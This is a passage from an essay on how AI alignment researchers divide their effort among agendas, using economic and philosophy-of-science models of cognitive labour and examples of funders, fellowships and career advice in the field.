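Researchers could instead each join the agenda where they would raise the group's chance most, given where the others are. Dividing an agenda's weight by its headcount follows the same reasoning but assumes a different returns curve. If the ten choose one at a time, the first four join A. The fifth would add 5.7 points on A and 6 on B, so she joins B. The last five join A, B, A, B and A in turn, so the group ends up with seven on A and three on B without a leader or a plan.

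The result is very different if all ten start on A and reconsider at the same time. Each sees nine colleagues on A and works out that she would add more on B. All ten move, and the group's chance falls to 0.268. At the next review they find A empty and all move back.

They could avoid this by each choosing at random, even if they knew nothing about each other's choices. If each goes to B with probability 0.3, they will miss the exact split about three times in four, but the group's chance still averages 0.684. That average achieves more than three quarters of the possible gain over putting everyone on A.

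Finally, researchers may care mainly about credit. Suppose that those who solve the problem share the credit equally. With ten people on A, each expects 0.625 / 10 = 0.0625 of it. A researcher who moved to B would be alone there but expect only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so she stays. Each person's expected credit is never lower than 0.0625 on A or higher than 0.06 on B, so credit-seekers all choose A, whichever agenda they start on.

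### Can ambition divide a field?

That last result seems to contradict the best-known argument on the subject. Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that people who want credit can divide research better than people who only want the truth.

Kitcher began by imagining that an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier in 1787 tips the evidence against phlogiston, the substance chemists had thought burning materials release. Just before noon the old theory is ahead by 51 to 49, and just after noon it is behind by the same margin. If all chemists pursue the better-supported theory, they all switch as soon as they hear the news. A ruler in charge of chemistry would have wanted some chemists working on each theory throughout. Kitcher also mentions Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that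 no force could move the continents. Geologists later accepted that continents do move.

An obvious reply is that scientists can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher answers that a scientist who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to do this, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. Doing so becomes rational once she considers what her colleagues are doing and wants the community to find the truth, whether or not she finds it herself.

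His main model concerns chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and in Kitcher's story they never find the answer. If each method's chance of success rises quickly at first and then levels off, the best number of people on the more promising method is:

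n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

N is the total number of people, p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly effort raises a method's chance of success. The ten-researcher example has this form with k = 0.223, and the formula gives 6.9 people on A. The case for dividing effort is stronger when N is large, k is large, and p₁ and p₂ are close.

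Truth-seekers can do even worse if they consider their colleagues' choices but each wants to belong to the group that finds the answer. Suppose nine of the ten are already working on B. The tenth has a 27% chance of being in a successful group if she joins them and a 14% chance if she starts on A alone. She therefore joins B, and the whole group stays on the worse agenda.

Kitcher then imagines chemists who want only a prize, which each member of the successful group is equally likely to win. He compares this to a lottery, where a ticket is worth less the more people hold one. So some chemists leave the crowded method for the neglected one, and the ratio of chemists using the two methods settles close to the ratio of p₁ to p₂.

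In the example, that would put seven people on A and three on B, which is the best split, but the credit-seekers all stay on A because the example doesn't meet a condition that Kitcher adds in a footnote. His result requires that the smaller group would almost certainly succeed if its method were right. Three people on B would fail 51% of the time even if B were right, so each of them can expect much less credit than B's 30% chance of being right suggests. The condition comes closer to holding as the community grows.

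| Researchers | Everyone on A | Credit-seekers (on A, on B) | Best split (on A, on B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.625 (10, 0) | 0.700 (7, 3) |
| 20 | 0.692 | 0.857 (16, 4) | 0.902 (12, 8) |
| 40 | 0.700 | 0.973 (29, 11) | 0.989 (22, 18) |

Too many credit-seekers choose A in all three cases, but with 20 researchers they already get about four fifths of the possible gain. So Kitcher is right that ambition can divide a field's effort, provided the favourite is crowded enough to make leaving it worthwhile.

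Differences in personal fit, which Kitcher left out, can have the same effect in a small group. Suppose that three of the ten researchers are theorists, each as productive on B as two ordinary researchers. If all three work on B, each expects 0.074 of the credit, slightly more than the 0.073 she would get by moving to A. The other seven do best on A. With each researcher seeking only credit, seven now work on A and three on B, and the group's chance of success rises to 0.775.

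Kitcher also considered agendas that need a critical mass. Suppose there are 20 researchers, and the right agenda has a 10% chance of success with one person, a 35% chance with two, and is certain to succeed with five. Everyone starts on A, where each expects 0.7 / 20 = 0.035 of the credit. Someone who moved to B alone would expect 0.031, so nobody moves. If two people move together, each expects 0.053. Others then follow until 14 people are on A and six on B, and the field is certain to succeed. Kitcher suggested that the head of a laboratory could start such a move by taking students along to a new method. Gap-fillers would not get stuck, because moving the twentieth person from A to B raises the field's chance of success.

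Dividing a field can be a mistake when it needs to act soon. In Kitcher's model of competing theories, putting everyone on the true theory is worth u₁, and putting everyone on the false one is worth −u₁. Dividing is worth a smaller amount, u₂, if it settles which theory is true. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, putting everyone on the more probable theory is worth only 0.02u₁ on average, so almost any useful division does better. If they are 0.7 and 0.3, it is worth 0.4u₁. If u₂ is half of u₁, dividing is better in that case only if it has more than an 80% chance of settling the question. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years might value early commitment highly and therefore want less diversity.

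### Winner takes all

Scientists rarely share credit as evenly as they do in the example. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit, however close the others were. Michael Strevens argued in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that this rule divides researchers among competing programmes especially well. His argument depends on the assumption that a second discovery of the same thing is worth nothing to society.

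Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme he called Marge, which rewards researchers for how much they raise their own project's chance of success. Suppose two projects aim at the same discovery and can both succeed, one with a 60% chance and the other with a 20% chance. An extra researcher would raise either chance by two percentage points, so Marge would reward her equally for joining either. But her help on the stronger project matters only if the weaker one fails, which has an 80% chance, while her help on the weaker project matters only if the stronger one fails, which has a 40% chance. She would therefore add twice as much to the chance of the discovery by joining the stronger project.

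The priority rule encourages her to choose the stronger project. Suppose that, if both projects succeed, each is equally likely to finish first. She would raise the stronger project's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, or the weaker project's by 1.4. The incentive favors the choice that benefits society more, but this 0.4-point difference is smaller than the difference in benefit to society.

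This advantage disappears in the ten-researcher example, where A and B can never both succeed. Rewarding people for their marginal contribution then makes them behave like gap-fillers, and they split seven and three. If ten equally able people race on A and the fastest takes all the credit, each expects a tenth of it, the same as if they shared it equally, so nobody leaves. How people divide credit within an agenda therefore matters as much as how agendas compete.

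Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, doubts that the first discoverer contributes everything. A first discovery has little value if it is false, and journals reward it before anyone has repeated the work. In one large psychology project, only about 39% of published findings held up when other researchers repeated the studies. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen could confirm the findings of only 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that the way news spreads through a community undermines the idea that the priority rule rewards people fairly for what they contribute.

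Romero's objection matters for alignment. The second team to test a detector for deceptive models may do more good than the first, because people might rely on a detector that doesn't work. Under strict priority, that second team would work on something else.

### Changing who gets the credit

If equal credit leaves too many people on A, assigning credit differently might move some of them. *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2011) studies researchers who choose among projects that vary in importance and difficulty. The ten-researcher example fits the paper's model if A has an importance of 0.7 and B has an importance of 0.3. In the worst case, sharing credit equally loses nearly half of the value that the best assignment would produce, but in this example it loses only about a tenth.

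They showed that apparently unfair credit can fix the problem, for example by rewarding some projects beyond their importance. If success on B earned 1.6 times its normal credit, the first three people to consider moving from A would gain by moving, but the fourth would not. Any multiplier between about 1.5 and 1.78 gives the same result. A bonus that is too large would send too many people to B, so whoever sets it needs to know roughly how promising both agendas are.

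The other method is to reward some researchers more than others for the same achievement. Suppose the ten have an agreed order of seniority, and the most senior person who solves the problem gets all the credit. A researcher then gets credit only if everyone senior to her on the same agenda fails, which is also the only case in which the group needs her. Her expected credit therefore equals what she adds to the group's chance of success, given the people senior to her. The fifth, seventh and ninth in seniority choose B, and the group reaches the seven-three split. This resembles the "Matthew effect", the tendency of famous scientists to get more than their share of credit, but here the unequal credit benefits the community by pushing junior people away from crowded topics.

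Seniority may not work this way in alignment. A junior researcher who joins a famous team often gains from its reputation instead of losing credit to it. Researchers may also lose less to competitors than either equal sharing or seniority implies. *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects* (Carmon, Fosli and Gruver, 2018), a student project, suggests that two groups who publish similar results at about the same time do not each lose half their credit. If everyone who solved the problem got full credit, working on A would be worth 0.14 however many people did so, and only a very large bonus for B would persuade anyone to switch.

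The model also leaves out time, as *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) points out, so an answer next year counts the same as one in 20 years. An alignment researcher who expects powerful systems soon would value the earlier answer more.

### What do researchers know about each other?

To fill gaps, each researcher needs to know where the others work and how promising each agenda is. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens in models like those of Kitcher and Strevens when researchers know less.

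They simulated 500 researchers choosing between two projects with the same potential and the same reward, one of which needed more people to realise it. They scattered the researchers across a square 35 units wide, with opposite edges joined, and let each see only colleagues within a certain distance. Distance represented how well people communicate, not how far apart they lived. When researchers could see everyone, they divided themselves well. When they could see no further than 12 units, most chose the easier project, although the best division had most of them on the harder one. When they could see less than seven units, nobody chose the harder project.

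The ten-researcher example shows why. Suppose each gap-filler sees only three colleagues and ignores the other six. Even if all three are on A, she believes she would be the fourth person there and add 7.2 points, compared with 6 on B. All ten reason this way, so they all join A.

Real researchers know that they can't see everyone, so they could treat the people they know as a sample of the whole field. Muldoon and Weisberg thought this would not help much, because people mostly know colleagues who do similar work, which biases the sample, and they rarely know the size of the field. Not knowing the size is less of a problem in alignment, which has at least a rough public headcount, although the headcount's categories are unreliable.

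Muldoon and Weisberg also let researchers disagree about how hard each project was, while keeping their average estimate correct. This put between 1% and 7% of them on the wrong project, or up to 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. With 500 researchers, too many chose the easier project, but with 50, too many chose the harder one. The effects of disagreement and poor information sometimes partly cancelled out, because some researchers overestimated the harder project and so joined it.

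Disagreement is more useful when people simply back their favourite. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that scientists who disagree about which method is best will spread across methods even if they all want only the truth. Suppose the ten researchers' estimates of A's chances are normally distributed around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 16% of such researchers would mistakenly think B more likely to succeed. If each backs her own favourite, the group's chance of success averages 0.672, compared with 0.625 when everyone agrees.

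A mistake that everyone shares is more dangerous. If all ten believed that A had a 90% chance, even gap-fillers would stay on A, because the first person on B would expect to add less than the tenth on A. The same is true for any shared estimate above about 88%. Filling gaps therefore gives little protection when everyone is overconfident about the same agenda.

### Exploring unknown ground

In these models, researchers choose from a fixed list of projects, but the mathematician's idea is not on anyone's list. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead models exploration, representing possible approaches to a topic as points on a landscape, where higher points stand for more significant results. Scientists learn how high a point is only by going there. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have tried successfully, while "mavericks"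 avoid them. Weisberg and Muldoon reported that mavericks stimulate followers to discover more, and that many research domains do best with a mixture of the two.

Two replies in 2015 questioned this. In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson attributed the case for mixed populations to errors in the original analysis. They also argued that deliberately seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy, and that learning from others may help little on complicated landscapes, where a good approach can sit next to a useless one.

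Johanna Thoma, in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, thought that the original model implied that everyone should be a maverick, and attributed this to implausible assumptions about how scientists search. In her alternative model, a mixture does better, as long as scientists can move reasonably far from their current topic and know something about work unlike their own. Her explorers help because other people notice and develop what they find.

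Thoma's conditions are useful to the mathematician. If no one outside agent foundations would read her results or could build on them, her exploration would do the field much less good than the landscape picture implies. These models give her no general reason to prefer an idea just because it is new.

*A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) treats new theories as something researchers must spend time creating. In this model, the value of contributing to a theory rises with the number of people who currently work on it, because they can specialise and share tools. It falls with the number of contributions they have already made, because they answer the best questions first. For a newcomer the value is:

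(current researchers + 1)^α / (past contributions + 1)

The exponent α measures the benefit of working together. Starting a new theory always has a value of 1. Suppose α is 1.5 and ten people each make one contribution a year to the same theory. After one year, joining them is worth 3.3, so most newcomers should do so. After five years, joining is worth 0.7, so starting a new theory is better. Simulated communities that follow this rule go through cycles, concentrating on one theory and then moving to another. A crowded agenda can therefore be healthy at one stage and exhausted at another, and a headcount from a single year can't show which stage it has reached.

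The same paper describes an earlier warning by the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf that if a theory becomes more attractive with every scientist who adopts it, a community can fail to switch when a better one appears. The cycles depend on people noticing that a theory has run out of good questions, which is hard in alignment because feedback is slow.

### Can a field share its results too quickly?

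Better communication seems to solve many of these problems, but it can also make everyone give up on a good idea at once. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who choose between two methods, test the one they currently think better and share the results with their contacts. Groups in which everyone shares with everyone agree sooner but are more likely to settle on the worse method. A few unlucky early results can lead the whole group to stop testing the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

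Zollman's real example is the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected bacteria, but in 1954 a large study failed to find any living in the stomach lining. Most researchers then dropped the idea until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it and turned out to be right.

A calculation shows how sharing can cause this. Suppose an established method works half the time and a new one works 55% of the time, though nobody knows this yet. Five teams each try the new method ten times.

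| | Teams decide separately | Teams pool their 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| New method is better (55%): everyone drops it | 0.1% | 20% |
| New method is worse (45%): somebody keeps using it | 97% | 28% |

A team that decides alone drops the new method if it works fewer than five times, and five teams that pool their results drop it if it works fewer than 25 times in total. A single team wrongly drops the better method 26% of the time. Pooling makes each decision slightly more accurate, but when the decision is wrong, all five teams make the same mistake. When teams decide separately, at least one almost always keeps using the new method, whether it is good or bad.

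Zollman found that scientists who start with strong and differing opinions keep testing different methods even when they share all their results. Poor communication can also preserve this variety, but a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may keep disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter.

Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general the result is (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was difficult, with few researchers, little data and little difference between the methods. When learning was easier, limiting communication had no such benefit, and groups that communicated more reached the right answer sooner.

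Agent foundations resembles the difficult case, since it has few people and ambiguous results. One prominent failure could end work on an idea that deserved another attempt. Applied interpretability has hundreds of researchers and quicker experiments, so the argument for keeping its groups apart is weaker. Neither case justifies hiding results, because researchers can publish everything and still let a few people continue after most have lost interest.

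### Which conditions do alignment researchers meet?

Alignment researchers share an aim more than Kitcher's prize-hunters do, since many entered the field to reduce the risks from AI, but they also need salaries, grants and publications. The ten-researcher example suggests that a mixture of motives may be enough. If seven people want credit and three fill gaps, the seven choose A, the three choose B, and the group reaches the best split. With only two gap-fillers, its chance of success is still 0.691. The three gap-fillers can each expect about a third less credit than they would get by moving to A, so they may not last if funders look only at results.

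In the models, researchers share a goal and everyone recognises a correct answer. A shared wish to make AI safe is a looser kind of agreement, and researchers who mean different things by alignment may each see a gap in a different place. Kitcher's credit-seekers also earn credit only by solving the problem, whereas alignment researchers can earn it for quick results that do nothing to solve the problem.

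Researchers can see only some of each other's choices. The field is small enough to list most of its organisations, but the list comes out long after people have chosen, and it can't show which projects newcomers are about to join. The mathematician probably knows more about her friends' work than about the work of several hundred strangers. The same situation misled Muldoon and Weisberg's simulated researchers.

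Established researchers move at different times. Viola stresses that a scientist always loses something by changing methods, and here that loss is helpful because it stops a whole field from moving at once. Newcomers are more likely to move together, since they enter training programmes in cohorts and read the same advice. Suppose five people already work on A and five newcomers arrive on the same day. Each sees an empty B and joins it, giving a five-five split and a chance of 0.672. If they had chosen in turn, the chance would have been 0.700. This mistake lowers the chance much less than having all ten move would, and the next cohort can correct it if training is short enough for them to see the result.

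Alignment researchers clearly meet the condition of differing beliefs. The experts who rated circuit analysis disagreed sharply about its importance, and such disagreement keeps people working on agendas that the majority would abandon. It protects those agendas less among beginners, who are more prone to information cascades.

The models therefore give some reason to expect that researchers will keep working on several agendas without anyone directing them. They give much less reason to expect the right number of people on each, and most of the errors they predict put too many people on the agenda that already looks easier or more promising. The mathematician can learn more from a small headcount in theory research if she can find out how many others are about to respond to it. If she can't, and she has no strong advantage in either agenda, it would be reasonable to draw lots with odds that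 match the split she thinks the field needs.

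## What coordination could improve the division of effort?

A newcomer who draws lots to choose her research does so because she doesn't know what everyone else is about to work on. Other people could tell her, and they could also change her options by funding particular kinds of work or opening training places in them. Several groups in AI safety already do these things, although there is little evidence yet on how well these efforts work.

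### Starting from the whole field

80,000 Hours recommends a portfolio approach, in which members of a community list every opportunity that meets a common standard and work out how many people each one would ideally have. Each member then asks how she could best move the community towards that division over the next few years.

The bar is the least that a person's work must add to be worth doing. In the earlier example of 100 researchers and two agendas with weights of 3 and 1, the bar is 0.04, because one more person adds that much on either agenda when the split is ideal. If even the first person on a third agenda would add only 0.02, no one should work on that agenda.

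In full, 80,000 Hours' rough guess at the ideal division of a community's effort is:

- 40% in the most effective problem area
- 23% in the next one or two
- 12% in research on what the priorities should be
- 15% across neglected areas that might later come top
- 10% in areas with a high chance of success

These guesses cover whole causes, such as global health and the risks from AI, not agendas within alignment. They assume that everyone agrees on the priorities and that each area could absorb a similar amount of effort. The possible error of ten percentage points or more is large relative to the smaller figures, and could reduce the last one to nothing or double it.

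The reasoning behind the split is more useful to alignment researchers than the percentages. Part of that reasoning is that a group should explore more than its members would if each worked alone. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of discovering an agenda on which people would be 10% more productive. If she alone could use the discovery, looking for it would be worth 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of a researcher's output. If 100 people would switch to the new agenda, it would be worth 0.5, and if only ten would, 0.05. Exploration is therefore more valuable when more researchers are willing to switch.

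80,000 Hours suggests that a community should spend 5% to 30% of its resources on gaining information, including trying new approaches. For the 620 FTEs on the 2025 list, that would be 31 to 186 FTEs. It is hard to say whether alignment already meets this target, because almost any research project could count as gaining information.

### Telling people what is missing

Sharing information is probably the form of coordination that takes the least effort. As 80,000 Hours points out, making 1,000 people 1% more effective is like adding ten people. By the same arithmetic, a map of research agendas that made 620 researchers 1% more effective would be like adding about six, and one or two people could probably compile it. A map helps newcomers find unfamiliar work and the people who do it. It doesn't show what the field lacks, so some groups ask employers about that.

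For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS with researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. They sorted researchers into three types. "Connectors" develop new ideas that link theory with experiments, "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, and "Amplifiers" have enough technical knowledge to manage people and projects well. Most organisations wanted Iterators, though those with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators. Few wanted Connectors, partly because a Connector had usually founded the organisation to pursue their own idea.

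MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews.

| | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most wanted for research | Iterators | Iterators |
| Demand for Connectors | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expected it to rise within two years |
| Main shortage | Iterators and Amplifiers | Senior people who can supervise others |

Organisations expected to need more Connectors because AI agents would take over much of the routine experimental work. This is encouraging for the mathematician, who is closer to a Connector than to the other two types. If she had followed the 2024 findings, she might have trained as an Iterator just as demand for them was about to fall.

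But she shouldn't rely much on the newer forecast either. MATS describes it as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and in 2024 the interviewees didn't consistently agree in their predictions about future needs. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 report had held up, someone replying for MATS said that nobody had expressly assessed this and suggested looking again in two years. Still, Ryan Kidd of MATS cited the 2024 interviews some 18 months later, on the podcast Into AI Safety, to support recruiting more Amplifiers.

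Surveys of employers also miss agendas that nobody has started, because they measure what existing organisations want to hire. If every newcomer followed such a survey, those organisations would fill their vacancies, but new agendas would rarely begin. MATS partly recognises this, since its 2025 report suggests that training people to set new agendas may benefit the field more than training more people for the current ones.

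A field with few jobs can still have many applicants. According to yams and colleagues, many aspiring Connectors were already applying to MATS and similar programmes in 2024, and the field may have been attracting too many inexperienced ones. Telling newcomers only that agent foundations has few researchers could therefore produce more people with untested ideas and no employer. A useful notice would also include how many people had recently applied, how many had found a supervisor, and what the others were doing a year later.

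### Paying for particular work

Funders can pay people to fill a gap as well as describe it. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million and asked for only 300 words at the first stage. It starred 8 of its 21 research areas, four of them in adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to break the safeguards that another has built.

The call was also meant to reduce crowding within an agenda. It invited new ways of finding the concepts a model represents, beyond sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied method. Much recent interpretability work uses sparse autoencoders, so the call could spread researchers across more methods without requiring any of them to leave interpretability.

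The high bar for entirely new agendas is harder to justify, because Open Philanthropy thought the current approaches might all fail on superintelligent systems. The bar makes sense if most such proposals are weak, but it probably also deters some people with good ideas.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, launched a fund in 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropic funders, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The fund tried to draw in people from other disciplines, and Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) lists information theory, cryptography, computational complexity theory and cognitive science among the fund's priorities. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects could aim either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or to design systems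 that don't attempt them.

The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million and later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applicants succeeded. The average grant was about £450,000. The funded projects covered fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics.

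The UK fund has an advantage over calls that mainly persuade existing alignment researchers to change topic, because recruiting outsiders takes almost nobody away from other alignment agendas. Myers found that it is expensive to move established scientists far from their past work, so it helps that a cryptographer can keep using her old methods.

It is too early to judge the research, because the institute announced its first grants only in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) also promised a second round. By August, according to the fund's website, a similar programme was unlikely to run in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Anyone who had spent the spring preparing an alignment proposal for the summer would have had to look elsewhere. A single round can pay for a project,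 but people deciding whether to retrain need to know whether funding will be available in three years.

If an agenda needs several people before it produces anything, a funder could offer five researchers grants to work on it that take effect only if all five accept. None of them would then risk being the only one to switch to it.

### Who gets a mentor

Funding doesn't help a newcomer much if nobody can supervise her. The organisations MATS interviewed in 2025 had so few senior people to spare that they mostly hired researchers who needed little supervision. These organisations relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted, and used fellowships to watch candidates at work. The people who choose a fellowship's mentors therefore influence which agendas will have experienced researchers several years later.

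In the example of two agendas with 90 and 10 researchers and weights of 3 and 1, suppose a fellowship can train five more people, all of whom will stay. They would add ln(15/10) = 0.41 on the smaller agenda and 3 × ln(95/90) = 0.16 on the larger one, so places on the smaller agenda are worth two and a half times as much. Those places are also riskier, because if a mentor gives up half her working time and none of the trainees stays, the smaller agenda loses about three times as much as the larger one would.

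The way fellowships select people also favours some kinds of researcher. The research phase at MATS lasted ten weeks in 2024, but the relevant skills usually take years to develop, so yams and colleagues say it was more reliable to admit people who already had most of them. Iterators are easy to recognise from their publications and how fast they code, but the interviewees thought that identifying a good Connector usually took several experts and weeks of conversation. A programme that wanted equal numbers of both could easily end up with mostly Iterators.

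Some changes that would make hiring more efficient could make this worse. Several organisations told MATS they would like four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates. Others complained that even three-month projects were too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who work well only under close supervision. In a four-week trial, an employer would learn whether the mathematician can run experiments, but very little about her theoretical work.

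MATS also reports demand for standard mentor evaluations of qualities such as independence and the ability to choose promising problems. These evaluations could help a theorist who has little to publish yet. They would help her less if employers trusted only evaluations by mentors they already knew, since most of those mentors work on popular agendas.

A few programmes have tried to widen the range of approaches. Refine, an incubator that the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022, gave a handful of people about three months to develop their own alignment ideas instead of joining an established agenda. Because it was so small and short, a disappointing result could mean that the ideas were poor, that the participants needed longer, or that they lacked the right support. PIBBSS runs fellowships that help researchers who study intelligent behaviour in other fields, such as biology and the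 social sciences, apply what they know to AI safety. Like the UK fund, it can bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on alignment.

The software company AE Studio runs a "neglected approaches" programme that isn't committed to any one agenda. It looks for promising ideas that few people are testing, builds prototypes, and works with theorists who could use the help of engineers. This takes little effort and shows whether an idea deserves more people. It works best for ideas that can be turned into experiments, so the mathematician's theory of self-modifying systems might be too abstract for it.

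Some alignment researchers would move money from established agendas to talented newcomers, who would work independently on the hardest problems. They hope that people with little contact with the field will not inherit its assumptions. But the newcomers may also repeat the field's mistakes, and a funder would struggle to tell which of them were making progress.

### The case against central direction

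If coordination means that one organisation decides what the field needs, that organisation's mistakes spread to everyone. According to 80,000 Hours, which would prefer more diverse funding, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provides most of the money given in the name of effective altruism. It supports career advice and training as well as research. It was the largest donor to 80,000 Hours in 2023, and MATS thanks it for a donation. A wrong view of an agenda could therefore reach a newcomer through career advice, training and research, even if nobody intended it.

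Having several funders reduces this risk if they make different mistakes. Suppose a funder rejects 30% of good ideas and accepts 30% of bad ones. The table compares one such funder with four, any of which can fund an idea alone.

| | Good idea gets no funding | Bad idea gets funding from somebody |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 30% |
| Four funders with independent errors | 0.8% | 76% |
| Four funders who share half their errors | 15% | 61% |

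Four funders who judge independently will almost never all miss the same good idea. But if half of each funder's errors come from mistakes that all four share, a good idea goes unfunded 15% of the time, and adding more funders of the same kind would barely help.

Alignment has several funders, but their judgements may not be fully independent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports grants chosen by a group of recommenders, who worked in separate tracks but often judged applications from other tracks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants, worth more than $5 million in total, that followed funding calls on subjects such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. The Forum is an industry body for AI companies, and some of its members also contribute to the UK fund. Different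 funders may consult the same experts.

The table's last column shows a disadvantage of having many funders. A useless project wastes only one grant, which may be acceptable if fewer good ideas are missed. But a harmful project, such as one that makes dangerous systems easier to build, could do as much damage with one backer as with four. 80,000 Hours discusses this problem as the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious person decides for the group because anyone can act alone. It suggests following the median view when an action is risky. Funders could therefore back unusual ideas independently, but consult each other about those that might be dangerous.

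Funders may also each wait for another to pay. 80,000 Hours says this leaves charities raising money for longer than necessary, and suggests that interested donors each offer a share in proportion to their total giving. Alternatively, each donor can fund anything that clears the common bar, without comparing it with every other option. This suits specialists, because someone who knows theory well can fund a good theorist without assessing every interpretability project.

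Planners also lack knowledge that individual researchers have. Suppose a field needs 15 people to move from a large agenda to a small one. A planner who knew only the headcounts might pick people who would be useless on the small agenda. If a funder gradually raised the grants for the small agenda until 15 suitable people applied, it would tend to get those who had least to lose by moving. Some would apply only for the money, so the funder would still have to judge their proposals, but it wouldn't need to know in advance how well each researcher could do each job.

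Finally, announcing a gap may attract too many people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that the field had spent at least a year calling for more people, including from other professions, and that they were now arriving. It draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety. Most of those 18 came forward after reading an earlier article by the same team, so they may not be typical. Still, organisations told MATS around the same time that they couldn't absorb all the talented junior researchers who wanted to join.

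The same thing could happen to a single agenda. In the example with 90 and 10 researchers, the smaller agenda has room for 20 newcomers if nobody leaves the larger one. An adviser recommends it to 300 people, expecting about one in 15 to join, but one in five does. After those 60 join, one more person would add only 1/70 = 0.014, less than half of the 0.033 they would add on the larger agenda.

The adviser could avoid this by telling 50 people at a time and counting how many join. Ten would join from each group, so the adviser would fill the gap after two groups and stop. This works only if people are counted as soon as they commit. If they were counted only after they had finished training and appeared on a staff list, all 300 would have heard the advice long before the first ten were counted. A simple register of plans, updated monthly, would be more useful here than a careful annual census.

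It would also help if newcomers didn't all consult the same adviser. Advisers who disagreed about agendas would steer people towards different ones, although some newcomers would then get worse advice than others. 80,000 Hours says it would be happy to see other organisations offer career advice.

### How could anyone test a programme?

A programme that moves people to neglected agendas may not improve anything, because they may achieve less there than they would have elsewhere. To find out, its organisers would need to know what people would have done without it. They could record every applicant's first choice before giving any advice, using the same private rankings that would help to detect herding.

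They could then stagger the advice by giving some cohorts current headcounts, recent applications and the number of available mentors at the start of the course, and giving other cohorts the same information only after they had chosen their projects. Assigning the cohorts at random would make the comparison fair. Giving different advice to people within one cohort would be simpler, but they would probably discuss it with each other.

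Even a large effect would take time to detect. Suppose 10% of trainees normally choose a neglected agenda and the advice raises this to 20%. A study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if people in the same cohort influence each other. Several programmes would probably have to pool their records.

Assessing what the trainees go on to produce is harder. Two or three years later, reviewers could judge each trainee's best work without knowing which advice that trainee had received. The review should include trainees who left alignment, because otherwise it would count Bob's results and miss Alice's departure. Neglected agendas often produce results slowly, so reviewers would also need to look at unfinished work and check whether anyone else had been able to use it.

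Funders already know some of the people they would need to follow for a similar study. The UK institute shortlisted 41 proposals that it did not fund. If it followed those applicants as well as the 60 it funded, it could learn how many of the unfunded applicants found money elsewhere, how many dropped the idea, and what they did instead. The comparison would overstate the effect of the grants, because reviewers presumably chose the better proposals. In a future round, the institute could fund the clear winners and hold a lottery among proposals that its reviewers couldn't rank. Later differences between the funded and unfunded applicants in the lottery would be due to the grants or to chance.
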